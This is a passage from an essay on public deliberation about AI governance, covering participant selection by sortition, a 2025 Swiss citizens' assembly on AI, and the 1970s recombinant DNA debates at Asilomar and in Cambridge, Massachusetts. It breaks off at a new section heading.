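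Even this question involves a value judgment about what to test for. According to the National Academies, assessments of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada concentrated on health and did not cover the effect on the local economy, or the unfairness many Nevadans felt at receiving the country's nuclear waste when their state had no nuclear power plants. Even if the assessments were accurate about health, they left out much of what people wanted to know.

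**Which jobs should stay human?** An engineer can say whether AI is able to teach a class or hear a court case, and an economist can estimate what it would cost. But neither has special authority on whether a child should have a human teacher or a defendant a human judge. The people affected also disagree among themselves. A doctor may want to protect the profession, while a patient in a village without a doctor would be glad to have an AI one. Both deserve to be heard, so a panel of only workers or only customers would be unfair.

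Some of these choices don't need a collective decision. People who want a human priest can go to one without stopping their neighbours from choosing differently. But if most parents chose cheap AI tutors and human tutoring became a luxury, the others would lose an option they valued. Individuals can't choose for themselves whether a judge or police officer is human. Legislatures already decide who may practise medicine or sit as a judge, so Himmelreich's objection applies. But legislators have little to guide them until somebody finds out what people think after hearing the arguments.

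**How much catastrophic risk is acceptable?** This decision involves both facts and values, as the earlier rule for delays shows. The chance of catastrophe and the chance of discovering the danger in time are matters of fact. But the size of the loss in a catastrophe depends partly on how much future generations count, and the harm of waiting depends on how we weigh the people who would die before a cure arrived. It may therefore seem reasonable for experts to estimate the chances and citizens to supply the values.

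That division would work if the experts agreed, but their estimates of doom differ widely. Somebody has to decide which estimates to use and how cautious to be about the rest, and that is partly a value judgement. It would be more sensible to follow Brooks and have citizens and experts work on the question together, with the citizens free to ask why the experts disagree. Citizens could also say which safeguards they would want at several levels of risk, and their answers would remain useful when the estimates changed.

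This is also the question on which people everywhere have the strongest claim to a say, but no procedure can include them all. A majority would not settle it either, because people who accept a risk of extinction accept it for everyone else too. *Defining the demos* would forbid any group to impose such a harm on outsiders, though by the same reasoning a group that blocked a cure might owe outsiders an explanation. Even if an assembly of Americans unanimously accepted a 1% risk after months of good discussion, a Bolivian whom nobody had consulted would still have reason to complain.

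## Who counts as the public and how participants are chosen

People can enter the debate about transformative AI through an election, as representatives of an organisation, by lottery, by answering an open invitation, or by acting uninvited. Each route suits different people and gives them a different claim to speak for others.

| Way of taking part | Whom it brings in | Whom it tends to leave out | In whose name they speak |
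|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Politicians and, through them, voters | Foreigners, children, people who don't vote | Their constituents |
| Stakeholder representation | Unions, firms, charities, professional bodies | People without an organisation | Their members or clients |
| Random selection | A cross-section of the people willing to serve | People who ignore the invitation or can't spare the time | Nobody individually; together, a population they resemble |
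| Open invitation | Anyone interested enough to reply | People who never hear of it or don't care | Themselves |
| Uninvited action | People with a grievance and some power to press it | People too weak or scattered to act | Themselves, or members who backed the action |

Elected politicians have the firmest claim to speak for others because voters can remove them, but that claim doesn't cover everyone they govern. For example, more than a quarter of Switzerland's residents are foreign nationals and cannot vote in its federal elections, no matter how much AI changes their work.

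Stakeholders bring detailed knowledge. In October 2025 about 60 experts from politics, government, business, research and civil society spent a day advising the Swiss justice office on a planned AI law. The office published the experts' conclusions in *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l’Europe sur l’IA* (2025), but warned that they were not necessarily representative or able to win a majority. A meeting like this can only include interests that somebody has organised. Tammy Mackenzie, who directs the Aula Fellowship for AI, complains in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that AI conferences rarely hear from prisoners, temporary foreign workers or people in poverty. Small businesses employ 68% of Canada's private-sector workers, but few can afford to send anyone to them.

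With an open invitation, organisers don't have to choose among organisations, but the participants are whoever is keen enough to take part. Between June and October 2025 the consultation platform Make.org asked the French how AI could improve their lives while limiting the risks. According to *Comment l’IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* (2025), 33,922 people took part and cast 102,236 votes on one another's proposals. Each region's share of the votes was within two percentage points of its share of the population. But men cast 57% of the votes, and people aged 45 to 54 cast 22%, though they make up 16% of the population. These shares are based on votes rather than people, so someone who voted on fifty proposals counted fifty times as much as someone who voted on one.

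Self-selection can skew the mix of opinions among participants in ways that don't show up in figures on age and region, as it did in the British debate on genetically modified crops. The 87% support for stricter ethical and legal rules on AI in the French exercise is therefore weak evidence of what the French as a whole think, although the proposals may still be good.

### What people outside technology have done

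Some of the most effective participants were not invited to take part. Members of the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that ended the strike, studios cannot treat AI output as a writer's work or make writers use AI, and they must tell writers when any material they give them was generated by AI. The guild did not win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts. About 99% of those voting approved the agreement, so the negotiators could fairly claim to speak for the guild. Writers in other countries, who compete with the same software, had no part in the agreement.

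A lawsuit gives people a different kind of authority. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying books from pirate libraries, and a judge let them represent the other affected copyright owners. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The same judge had ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal, so the authors won compensation for the piracy but no general say over training.

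People in other sectors have contributed in quite different ways:

- **Churches.** In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It opposes weapons that choose whom to kill and treats AI as a tool that must not replace human moral judgement. It speaks for Catholic teaching, which is not the same as what Catholics would say in a survey.
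- **Health workers.** In April 2024 nurses in San Francisco demonstrated against the way the hospital group Kaiser Permanente was introducing AI. They feared that software would override a nurse's judgement of how much care a patient needs.
- **Teachers.** The American Federation of Teachers announced an academy in July 2025 to train its members to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Teachers gained some influence over classroom tools, but from companies that sell them.
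- **Governments of poorer countries.** African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, treating lack of access as a danger alongside misuse.

Mackenzie gives another example of what such participants add. African delegates came to a conference in Ottawa partly to explain that the industry's supply chains start and end in their countries, where people mine the minerals, moderate content and trade in second-hand devices. Mackenzie wants Canada to issue visas faster to people like them. This administrative change could affect who gets heard more than another statement about inclusion would.

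Most of these interventions concern pay, working conditions and access, because the participants have experience and bargaining power in those areas. They are good evidence that outsiders raise questions technologists might neglect, but no union can negotiate an acceptable risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else.

### People abroad, children and future generations

Even a perfect sample of one country's adults would leave out most of the people with a claim to be heard. People in other countries can speak for themselves, and a global assembly can include some of them. The Global Assembly, held alongside the 2021 climate summit, used a lottery weighted by population to pick 100 places, where local organisations recruited members. Each of the 100 members corresponds to about 80 million people, so Switzerland, with nine million, could expect a seat at roughly one such assembly in nine.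 A global panel can show how people from very different places reason together, but it can't include people from every country, and there is no world government to receive its advice.

Children can take part too. In 2022 Ireland ran an assembly on biodiversity loss for 35 people aged 7 to 17, who presented their conclusions to the adult assembly on the same subject. A seven-year-old can't weigh estimates of catastrophic risk, but can explain what it is like to have a chatbot as a friend or tutor. Parents can't fully speak for their children, because they may want controls their children would resent, or value the convenience of a tutor their children dislike.

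Future generations can neither choose a representative nor correct one. Wales has a commissioner who reviews how public bodies treat the interests of people not yet born, but who cannot veto those bodies' decisions. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some of the residents drawing up its long-term plan to imagine that they lived in 2060. These residents gave more priority to difficult, slow tasks than did those who spoke as themselves. The exercise may make people more patient, but they are still guessing what future people would want. The guess is especially uncertain with AI, since someone speaking for people in 2100 could argue for a pause to prevent extinction or for faster development to bring cures sooner. Such a person is better understood as an advocate, whose arguments others can test, than as a representative.

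### How a lottery with quotas works

A mini-public is a small group of ordinary people, chosen to resemble a population, that deliberates on a public question. Its members are usually selected at random. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days and writes recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* reports 733 representative deliberations of this general kind between 1986 and October 2023, citing a database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

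Organisers normally select the members in four steps:

1. They draw thousands of names or addresses at random and send each an invitation.
2. People willing to serve reply and state their age, sex, education and other traits. They form the pool of volunteers.
3. The organisers set a quota for each trait from population statistics, for instance between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.
4. A computer draws a panel from the pool that satisfies all the quotas at once.

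The quotas are necessary because typically only 2% to 5% of people accept the invitation, and graduates accept more often than others. But quotas make the volunteers' chances of selection unequal. Suppose half the population are graduates, but 75 of the 100 people who volunteer for a panel of 20 are graduates. To match the population, ten seats must go to graduates and ten to the other volunteers, so each graduate has a 13% chance of selection and everyone else has a 40% chance. No lottery can meet this quota and also give every volunteer the same 20% chance.

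When a panel has to meet several quotas, a careless lottery makes volunteers' chances of selection more unequal than the quotas require. Suppose a panel of two needs one man and one woman, and one person under 40 and one over. Three older women, three younger men, one younger woman and one older man volunteer. The younger woman and the older man can serve only with each other, while any older woman can serve with any younger man, so there are ten possible panels. If each panel is equally likely, the younger woman and the older man each have a 10% chance of selection and everyone else has a 30% chance. But if the organisers give that pair a 25% chance and divide the remaining 75% equally among the other nine panels, all eight volunteers have a 25% chance.

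*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents LEXIMIN, an algorithm that makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as the quotas permit, then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on. In practice there are far too many possible panels to list, so LEXIMIN starts with a few that meet the quotas and calculates the fairest odds for drawing each one. It then looks for another panel that would make the odds fairer if added, and repeats both steps until no panel would help. Finally, it uses those odds to draw the winning panel.

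Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real panels, including these four, to compare LEXIMIN with an older, widely used algorithm. The older algorithm added members one at a time and was designed to avoid breaking a quota later.

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older algorithm | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
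| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% or less | 2.4% |
| 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% or less | 5.1% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

The older algorithm almost never chose some volunteers, especially those with several traits that were overrepresented in the pool. LEXIMIN was substantially fairer in nine of the ten cases. The exception was the panel in the bottom row, whose quotas were loose enough that the older algorithm had already worked fairly well.

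The organisers of an assembly in Michigan also used LEXIMIN to hold a draw that anyone could check. They converted its selection probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and picked the three digits live with lottery machines. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that their chance of selection was 4.7%.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that LEXIMIN draws from relatively few panels, so two volunteers might nearly always be selected together or hardly ever. It proposes keeping each person's chance of selection the same but otherwise making the draw as random as possible. People also drop out after the draw, which can break the quotas, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) develops a way to choose panels that can withstand some losses.

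LEXIMIN makes chances of selection as equal as possible within the pool of volunteers, but no algorithm of this kind can give a chance to people who never volunteered. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on a blog about selection by lottery, makes the related objection that quotas only "supposedly" compensate for a pool so unlike the population. Quotas do compensate for differences in the traits they cover, but not necessarily for other differences.

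### Who sat in the Swiss assembly on AI

In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex, which the Federal Statistical Office had supplied. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 people, roughly one in ten of those invited, answered an online questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and 40 took part, or one in 175 of those invited.

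The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, based on population statistics and the replies available. They then adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the panel close to those targets, rather than using the LEXIMIN algorithm. When somebody declined, they drew a replacement in the same way.

| Group | Number | University graduates | Political left (0–3) | Political right (8–10) |
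|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 734 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 11.2% |
| Volunteers | 177 | 49.2% | 27.3% | 6.8% |
| Members | 40 | 37.5% | 29.7% | 8.1% |

"University graduates" here includes graduates of universities of applied sciences. The figures on political views are based on where people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right). They leave out those who didn't answer, so they cover 663 respondents, 161 volunteers and 37 members.

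Graduates were more willing than other respondents to give up two weekends, but the weighted draw more than offset this. The panel had 15 graduates, whereas it would have had about 20 if it had matched their share of the volunteers. It is hard to say whether 15 was the right number because EPFL AI Center gives no population figure for comparison. If graduates were also more likely to answer the questionnaire, their 44.0% share of respondents was too high.

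People on the political right made up 11.2% of those who replied, 6.8% of those who volunteered and 8.1% of the final group of 37. That last share is three people, and matching the respondents would have taken four. One refusal by telephone could account for the difference, so the figures give little reason to criticise the final draw. The fall among volunteers deserves more attention, since it happened before the organisers chose anyone.

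In Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (2026), the political scientist Rikki Dean suggests that people increasingly regard citizens' assemblies as a left-wing cause. If right-wing voters stay away as a result, organisers will struggle to recruit a representative sample or hear the full range of views. Quotas can reserve seats for right-wing voters, but the few who volunteer may like assemblies more than other right-wing voters do.

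A small panel can't meet every target at once. This one had eight members from Jura and three from Neuchâtel, although Neuchâtel has more than twice as many inhabitants. Invitations went to people aged 16 and over, yet the age groups reported for the final panel start at 18.

The greatest uncertainty by far concerns the 6,266 people who did not reply. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew little about AI, and having to answer online may have discouraged some of the same people. Of those who did reply, 87% had used an AI tool. If 30% of the people invited were enthusiastic about AI and were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 46% of the respondents. Quotas for age, sex and education would barely reduce that error if enthusiasts were equally common in every group. A quota for enthusiasm would not help either, because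 nobody knows how many enthusiasts were among those who did not reply.

The members also voted regularly in Swiss referendums, and few were unemployed or short of money. More practical help might broaden the pool. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), a summary of an EU-funded policy brief, recommends childcare, transport and digital training, and warns that a demographically diverse assembly can still leave out people with several disadvantages at once. For example, a disabled migrant who works nights may fit three quotas but be unable to attend on Saturdays. Organisers could learn about people who stay away for other reasons by visiting a small random sample of them at home and asking a few of the same questions.

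### Four days and 20 proposals

The assembly met on the first and third weekends of November. On the first day the members agreed on discussion rules, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, and spoke with two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens. On the second day they questioned Salathé and other experts, did an exercise on unequal speaking time, and sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues. On the third day they reduced these to five and wrote objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, voted where they disagreed, and corrected the wording together on a large screen. They did all this without using AI.

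The 20 proposals include:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance
- a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses
- a label certifying that a person made a work, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use it
- more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people keep meeting one another.

A conference of AI researchers would be unlikely to make the proposal for sports clubs and scouts, which supports the argument that outsiders notice different things. Other proposals are more predictable. The members asked for lasting public funding of AI research and gave EPFL, their host, as an example of who should receive it. They may well have been right, since Swiss universities do need money, but the recommendation would have been more convincing if their host had not stood to benefit from it.

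The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than before. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether this change came from the information, the discussion or members' enjoyment of the four days. A high neutrality rating also doesn't rule out that the speakers left out an argument the members had never heard.

In the earlier survey, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities, 10% for technology companies and about 2% for social media companies. The university figure may be too high, because people who distrust universities had less reason to fill in a university's questionnaire. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, but 27% didn't know.

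Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 68% chose data protection, 41% chose ethical guidelines and transparency, and 40% chose the prevention of uncontrolled or dangerous AI. Loss of control was thus a common worry, but none of the assembly's five issues was mainly about it, although the members asked in their preamble for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. The members had chosen their own agenda, which protected them from being steered by an organiser but meant that they never had to decide how much catastrophic risk was acceptable.

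No authority had committed to responding to the proposals. The EPFL AI Center calls them a "working basis" for political and academic debate, and Salathé hopes to extend the exercise to the whole of Switzerland. Political support for such assemblies is mixed. In February 2026, the month the report came out, the canton of Geneva cancelled a separate assembly on democracy after a centre-right majority in its parliament objected that the assembly had no specific mandate. About 1,000 people had already registered. In June, campaigners launched a popular initiative to allow assemblies of 50 randomly selected people that would report to the cantonal parliament, according to La Télé's *Genève : initiative pour des assemblées citoyennes thématiques* (2026).

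The federal government is separately preparing its AI law, with a draft due by the end of 2026 and a public consultation to follow. The assembly's 40 members will be able to submit their views in that consultation on the same terms as anyone else.

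## Recombinant DNA: the scientists' meeting at Asilomar and the citizens' board in Cambridge

The Swiss assembly is too recent for anyone to know whether its advice was good, but genetic engineering offers an older case. In the 1970s a conference of scientists, and then a board of city residents, had to decide how to handle a technique that some biologists feared. People have since had fifty years to find out how dangerous it was.

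Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. Scientists insert it into a host cell, which copies it each time the cell divides. In the 1970s the usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and biologists worried that bacteria carrying a dangerous gene might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert into *E. coli* DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can make hamster cells grow out of control. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but he talked it over with colleagues and dropped that experiment a few months later. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments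 until they could discuss the hazards at an international meeting.

### The Asilomar conference

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers met in 2017. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Besides the journalists, the organisers invited people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, people picked by the session chairs, and experts on the hazards. One of four "nonscientific participants" recalls the meeting in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). The four were there to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped,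 rather than to tell them what the public wanted.

Science for the People, a left-wing group critical of the research, sent a document but no delegate. One member, the MIT biologist Jonathan King, said it would have been "a set-up" to have one left-winger among 150 people. Cobb quotes Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, as saying that most participants read the document and threw it away.

Several large questions were missing from the agenda:

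- **Weapons.** David Baltimore, opening the meeting for the organisers, called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then said that the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use, but the organisers left this out.
- **Altering people.** Scientists and their critics had been arguing since around 1960 about cloning and the control of human heredity. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, argues that Asilomar narrowed this debate to the risks of laboratory work.
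- **Money.** A few weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, were secretly patenting a key technique. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks that self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick if the news had come out.

The participants agreed on four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk of the experiment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Riskier experiments also required biological containment, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants postponed a few kinds of experiment, such as those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. In a show of hands, an overwhelming majority agreed that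 most other research could go ahead under these precautions.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines. Its advisory panel consisted mostly of scientists who were using the technique or planning to, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), a critical account in the magazine of Science for the People. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* notes that the panel did hold public meetings. NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure, and applied only to research that NIH funded, so a private company could ignore them.

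### Responsible restraint or rule by insiders

Admirers of Asilomar point out that the scientists raised the alarm about their own work before it had hurt anyone, stopped some of it for months, and accepted rules that would slow them down. The rules were to be strict at first and to change with the evidence, which is roughly what Collingridge later recommended. NIH relaxed its guidelines after researchers developed weakened bacteria and tested some of the feared experiments in a high-security laboratory. The research has caused no known public health crisis in fifty years. This doesn't prove that the rules prevented one, because the record would look the same if the experiments had been harmless all along. James Watson, who was at the meeting, thought they were harmless and wanted everyone to get on with their work.

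Critics call the same events self-regulation by insiders. King later said that the guidelines were "like having the tobacco industry write guidelines for tobacco safety". The agenda supports this charge of conflict of interest better than the rules do. The rules were fairly strict, but the organisers kept to hazards that better laboratories could contain and left out patents and weapons. Cobb believes that the participants accepted their own rules because they feared harsher ones from the federal government. Rules adopted for selfish reasons can still be good, and a sentence about weapons would probably not have achieved much. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret weapons programme using recombinant DNA, and continued it despite an international convention against biological weapons.

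Historians still disagreed about how to interpret the meeting at its fiftieth anniversary in February 2025. Luis Campos, who led the planning of an anniversary conference at Asilomar, described three rival accounts, which Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* summarises. In these accounts, the meeting was a model of ethical responsibility, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist attempt to escape regulation. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-government by scientists may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has ultimately bred "reactive distrust". Americans in 1976 also had other reasons for distrust, having just lived through Vietnam, Watergate and the exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis experiment.

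The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that he had come to believe researchers alone should not decide how science moves forward. The anniversary meeting brought together about 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous peoples. A fifth of the participants were younger researchers. Including more kinds of people made agreement harder. The participants produced 27 statements, each of which needed support from only a tenth of them, whereas the 1975 meeting had agreed on one set of rules. Cobb, who attended, noticed that they barely discussed the deliberate modification of dangerous viruses, although the organisers had proposed the topic.

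### Harvard's laboratory and the city council

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, Cambridge, Massachusetts, began public hearings on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory there. A local newspaper had put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover two weeks earlier. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast with recordings of the hearings, recounts that the councillor Barbara Ackerman learned of the plan at a university meeting, the day after watching *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a lethal organism from space. She told the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been feuding with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park.

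The hearings, on 23 June and 7 July 1976, drew crowds and television cameras. Vellucci demanded an absolute guarantee that there was no risk, which no scientist could honestly give. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist whose research was at stake, said that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. The councillor David Clem asked what he would do if one did. Ptashne answered that this was extremely unlikely, and Clem told him he had not answered the question.

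Clem soon realised that he couldn't assess the scientific risk, so he looked instead at how the guidelines had come about. He asked Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, whether she believed in civilian control of the military. He meant that people with a vested interest in an activity should not be in charge of both promoting and regulating it. A layman can judge that sort of question. The hearings were also open to criticism, since Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976).

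Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA research in the city for at least two years. Ptashne objected that this would stop nearly every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department, including many that nobody had called dangerous. The council instead imposed a three-month moratorium on research requiring P3 or P4 containment, and later extended it. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

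### Choosing the board

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a memorandum of 6 August, which the City of Cambridge (1976) sent to its council. Some people had recommended a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan rejected this because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted biologists and geneticists, who would at least understand the subject. Sullivan rejected them too, because the issue had reached the city as a result of scientists' disagreements, and knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views would be extremely hard to find. He also mentioned the worry that the experiments would be controlled by scientists with an interest in them. It therefore "seemed only reasonable" to appoint residents who could approach the subject without bias.

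Sullivan named the city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, as chairman, but Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members:

- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who took over as chairman
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former councillor who had chaired the council's health and hospitals committee
- John Brusch, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases
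- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, a nun and secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood committee and a director of a family and children's charity
- Sheldon Krimsky, a university scholar of urban development.

None of the board's members had done biological research, but they were hardly a cross-section of Cambridge. Brusch and Hughes had medical training, LeMessurier was used to calculating the risk of failure, and Hayes and Wheeler knew how the city government worked. Sullivan contacted people himself and asked them to serve, rather than using a lottery, so the board was not a mini-public in the usual sense. Park and Thacher admired its work but warned that other cities could not count on the same method, because it depended on the outlook of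 the official who chose the members.

### A hundred hours of work

Sullivan asked the board only whether P3-level research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants with his approval, request plans of the laboratories, and obtain reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. Its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Witnesses included NIH officials, laboratory technicians, and members of Science for the People. One member compared the process to jurors reaching consensus by wearing one another out.

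Krimsky wrote afterwards that many assurances of safety did not rest on hard data. Scientists had argued from analogy or evolutionary theory, or had extrapolated a long way from a few results. Some board members suspected that results obtained under ideal conditions would not hold up in an ordinary laboratory. Members could notice such gaps partly because scientists on the other side were available to point them out, but they could not fill the gaps themselves.

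In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended to the council that the research go ahead under conditions. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reported that two Harvard biologists praised the board. George Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had one reservation. The board wanted every P3 experiment to use at least an EK2 host, a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory, and Meselson thought this would be safe enough for P4 work. Hayes replied that the requirement added a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher".

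Vellucci still wanted a ban. On 7 February 1977 the council defeated his proposal and then adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, describes how Vellucci voted with the others but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, whoever was paying for the research, and added several requirements:

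- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its safety committee had to include a technician and at least one outsider from the community.
- Researchers had to check the purity of their bacteria and test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They also had to try to detect any escape of the bacteria into laboratory workers, for example by monitoring their intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
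- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories.
- Experiments that NIH considered too hazardous for P3 and EK2 containment were forbidden.

A violation could cost $200 a day, which Harvard could easily afford, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

Hayes said that the board had taken its extra precautions from other groups' reports. The EK2 rule, for example, came from a University of Michigan study. So the residents' main contribution was to judge which of the experts' ideas were worth adopting. But the rules on technicians and workers' health suggest that the board paid attention to people largely missing from Asilomar. King remembers that members of Vellucci's family washed glassware in the university laboratories, and that the mayor knew such places were not "angelic".

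The Cambridge board is a counterexample to the fear, common among opponents of public participation, that lay people will forbid whatever frightens them. The board could have recommended a ban, which some residents wanted, but its eight members studied the research for four months and came to support allowing it. The most determined opponent of the research was Vellucci, an elected politician who had held hearings on it. One hand-picked board can't show what lay people usually do, and a random panel might have included more opponents like Vellucci.

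Critics on the left thought the board had been too accommodating. Park and Thacher wanted it to ask who would profit from genetic engineering, who would bear the risks, and what the wider ecological dangers were, but its instructions did not cover these questions. The board acknowledged that the controversy raised deeper issues, and wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

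### Did the ordinance build an industry?

About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge, the city's director of environmental health, Sam Lipson, told Cambridge Day for the hearings' fiftieth anniversary in June 2026. Many people give the ordinance some of the credit. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call it the most restrictive in the country and argue that it unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment that "anchored the industry". MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* suggests that because companies knew what the city would allow, lenders and property developers could risk money on laboratories that would take years to pay off. Congress, by contrast, considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and never passed one.

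The history of Biogen, the best-known early arrival, fits this explanation only in part. In April 1981 the council extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial work and made companies pay for professional enforcement. But Biogen had announced its move to Cambridge the previous autumn, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, so the new rules can't have attracted it. The 1977 ordinance might have, because it showed that the city would permit research and had a system for supervising it. Biogen also had a simpler reason to come, since one of its founders, Phillip Sharp, worked at MIT and had shown the review board around, as *From Controversy to Cure* reports.

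Other companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and they needed laboratories. Clem, the councillor who had questioned Ptashne sharply, became the largest developer of biotechnology property east of the Mississippi, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023). Vellucci cast the only vote against the 1981 extension, but he came to Biogen's ribbon-cutting and declared that he had no fear of recombinant DNA "as long as it paid taxes". The history of one city is good evidence that strict rules need not drive an industry away, but much weaker evidence that they attract one. A better test of the ordinance would compare Cambridge with similar university cities that had weaker rules or none.

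### How far the comparison goes

A dangerous organism escaping from Harvard would have reached the people of Cambridge first, so a city board could plausibly speak for those most at risk. No city could do the same for frontier AI, because its users and possible victims live everywhere. Cambridge officials could also check a laboratory's air filters, count its mice and close it. Visiting a data centre would reveal very little about what a model can do, and closing the centre would not stop copies already running elsewhere.

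The board's question was also unusually manageable. It started from detailed federal rules and had only to decide whether they were enough to protect public health. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA from the beginning, says the debate almost completely ignored deliberate misuse, which is one of the main worries about AI today. At a national forum in March 1977, members of the public did raise larger issues, such as cloning and the creation of a master race. Wald observed with regret that people were relieved to turn from these to safety, because it was "a smaller and more handleable subject". A panel deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept from AI could not turn to a smaller subject in this way.

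The moratorium also held up little research. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, MIT's P3 laboratories were ready in late December 1976, and Harvard's would not be finished until about June 1977. The moratorium therefore delayed P3 experiments by about six weeks at MIT and not at all at Harvard. In the earlier calculation of when a delay is worthwhile, the loss from waiting was thus very small, and the board was almost certain to learn something in the meantime. An AI company that had to hold back a finished model for seven months would lose far more, and so might its users.

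Ackerman doubted that a permanent ban would have worked even for recombinant DNA research. If scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories, she said, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", the next town. Cambridge could add its own precautions without driving researchers away, partly because the NIH guidelines already applied to federally funded laboratories elsewhere in the country.

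## Genetically modified crops, embryo research and the Danish lay panels

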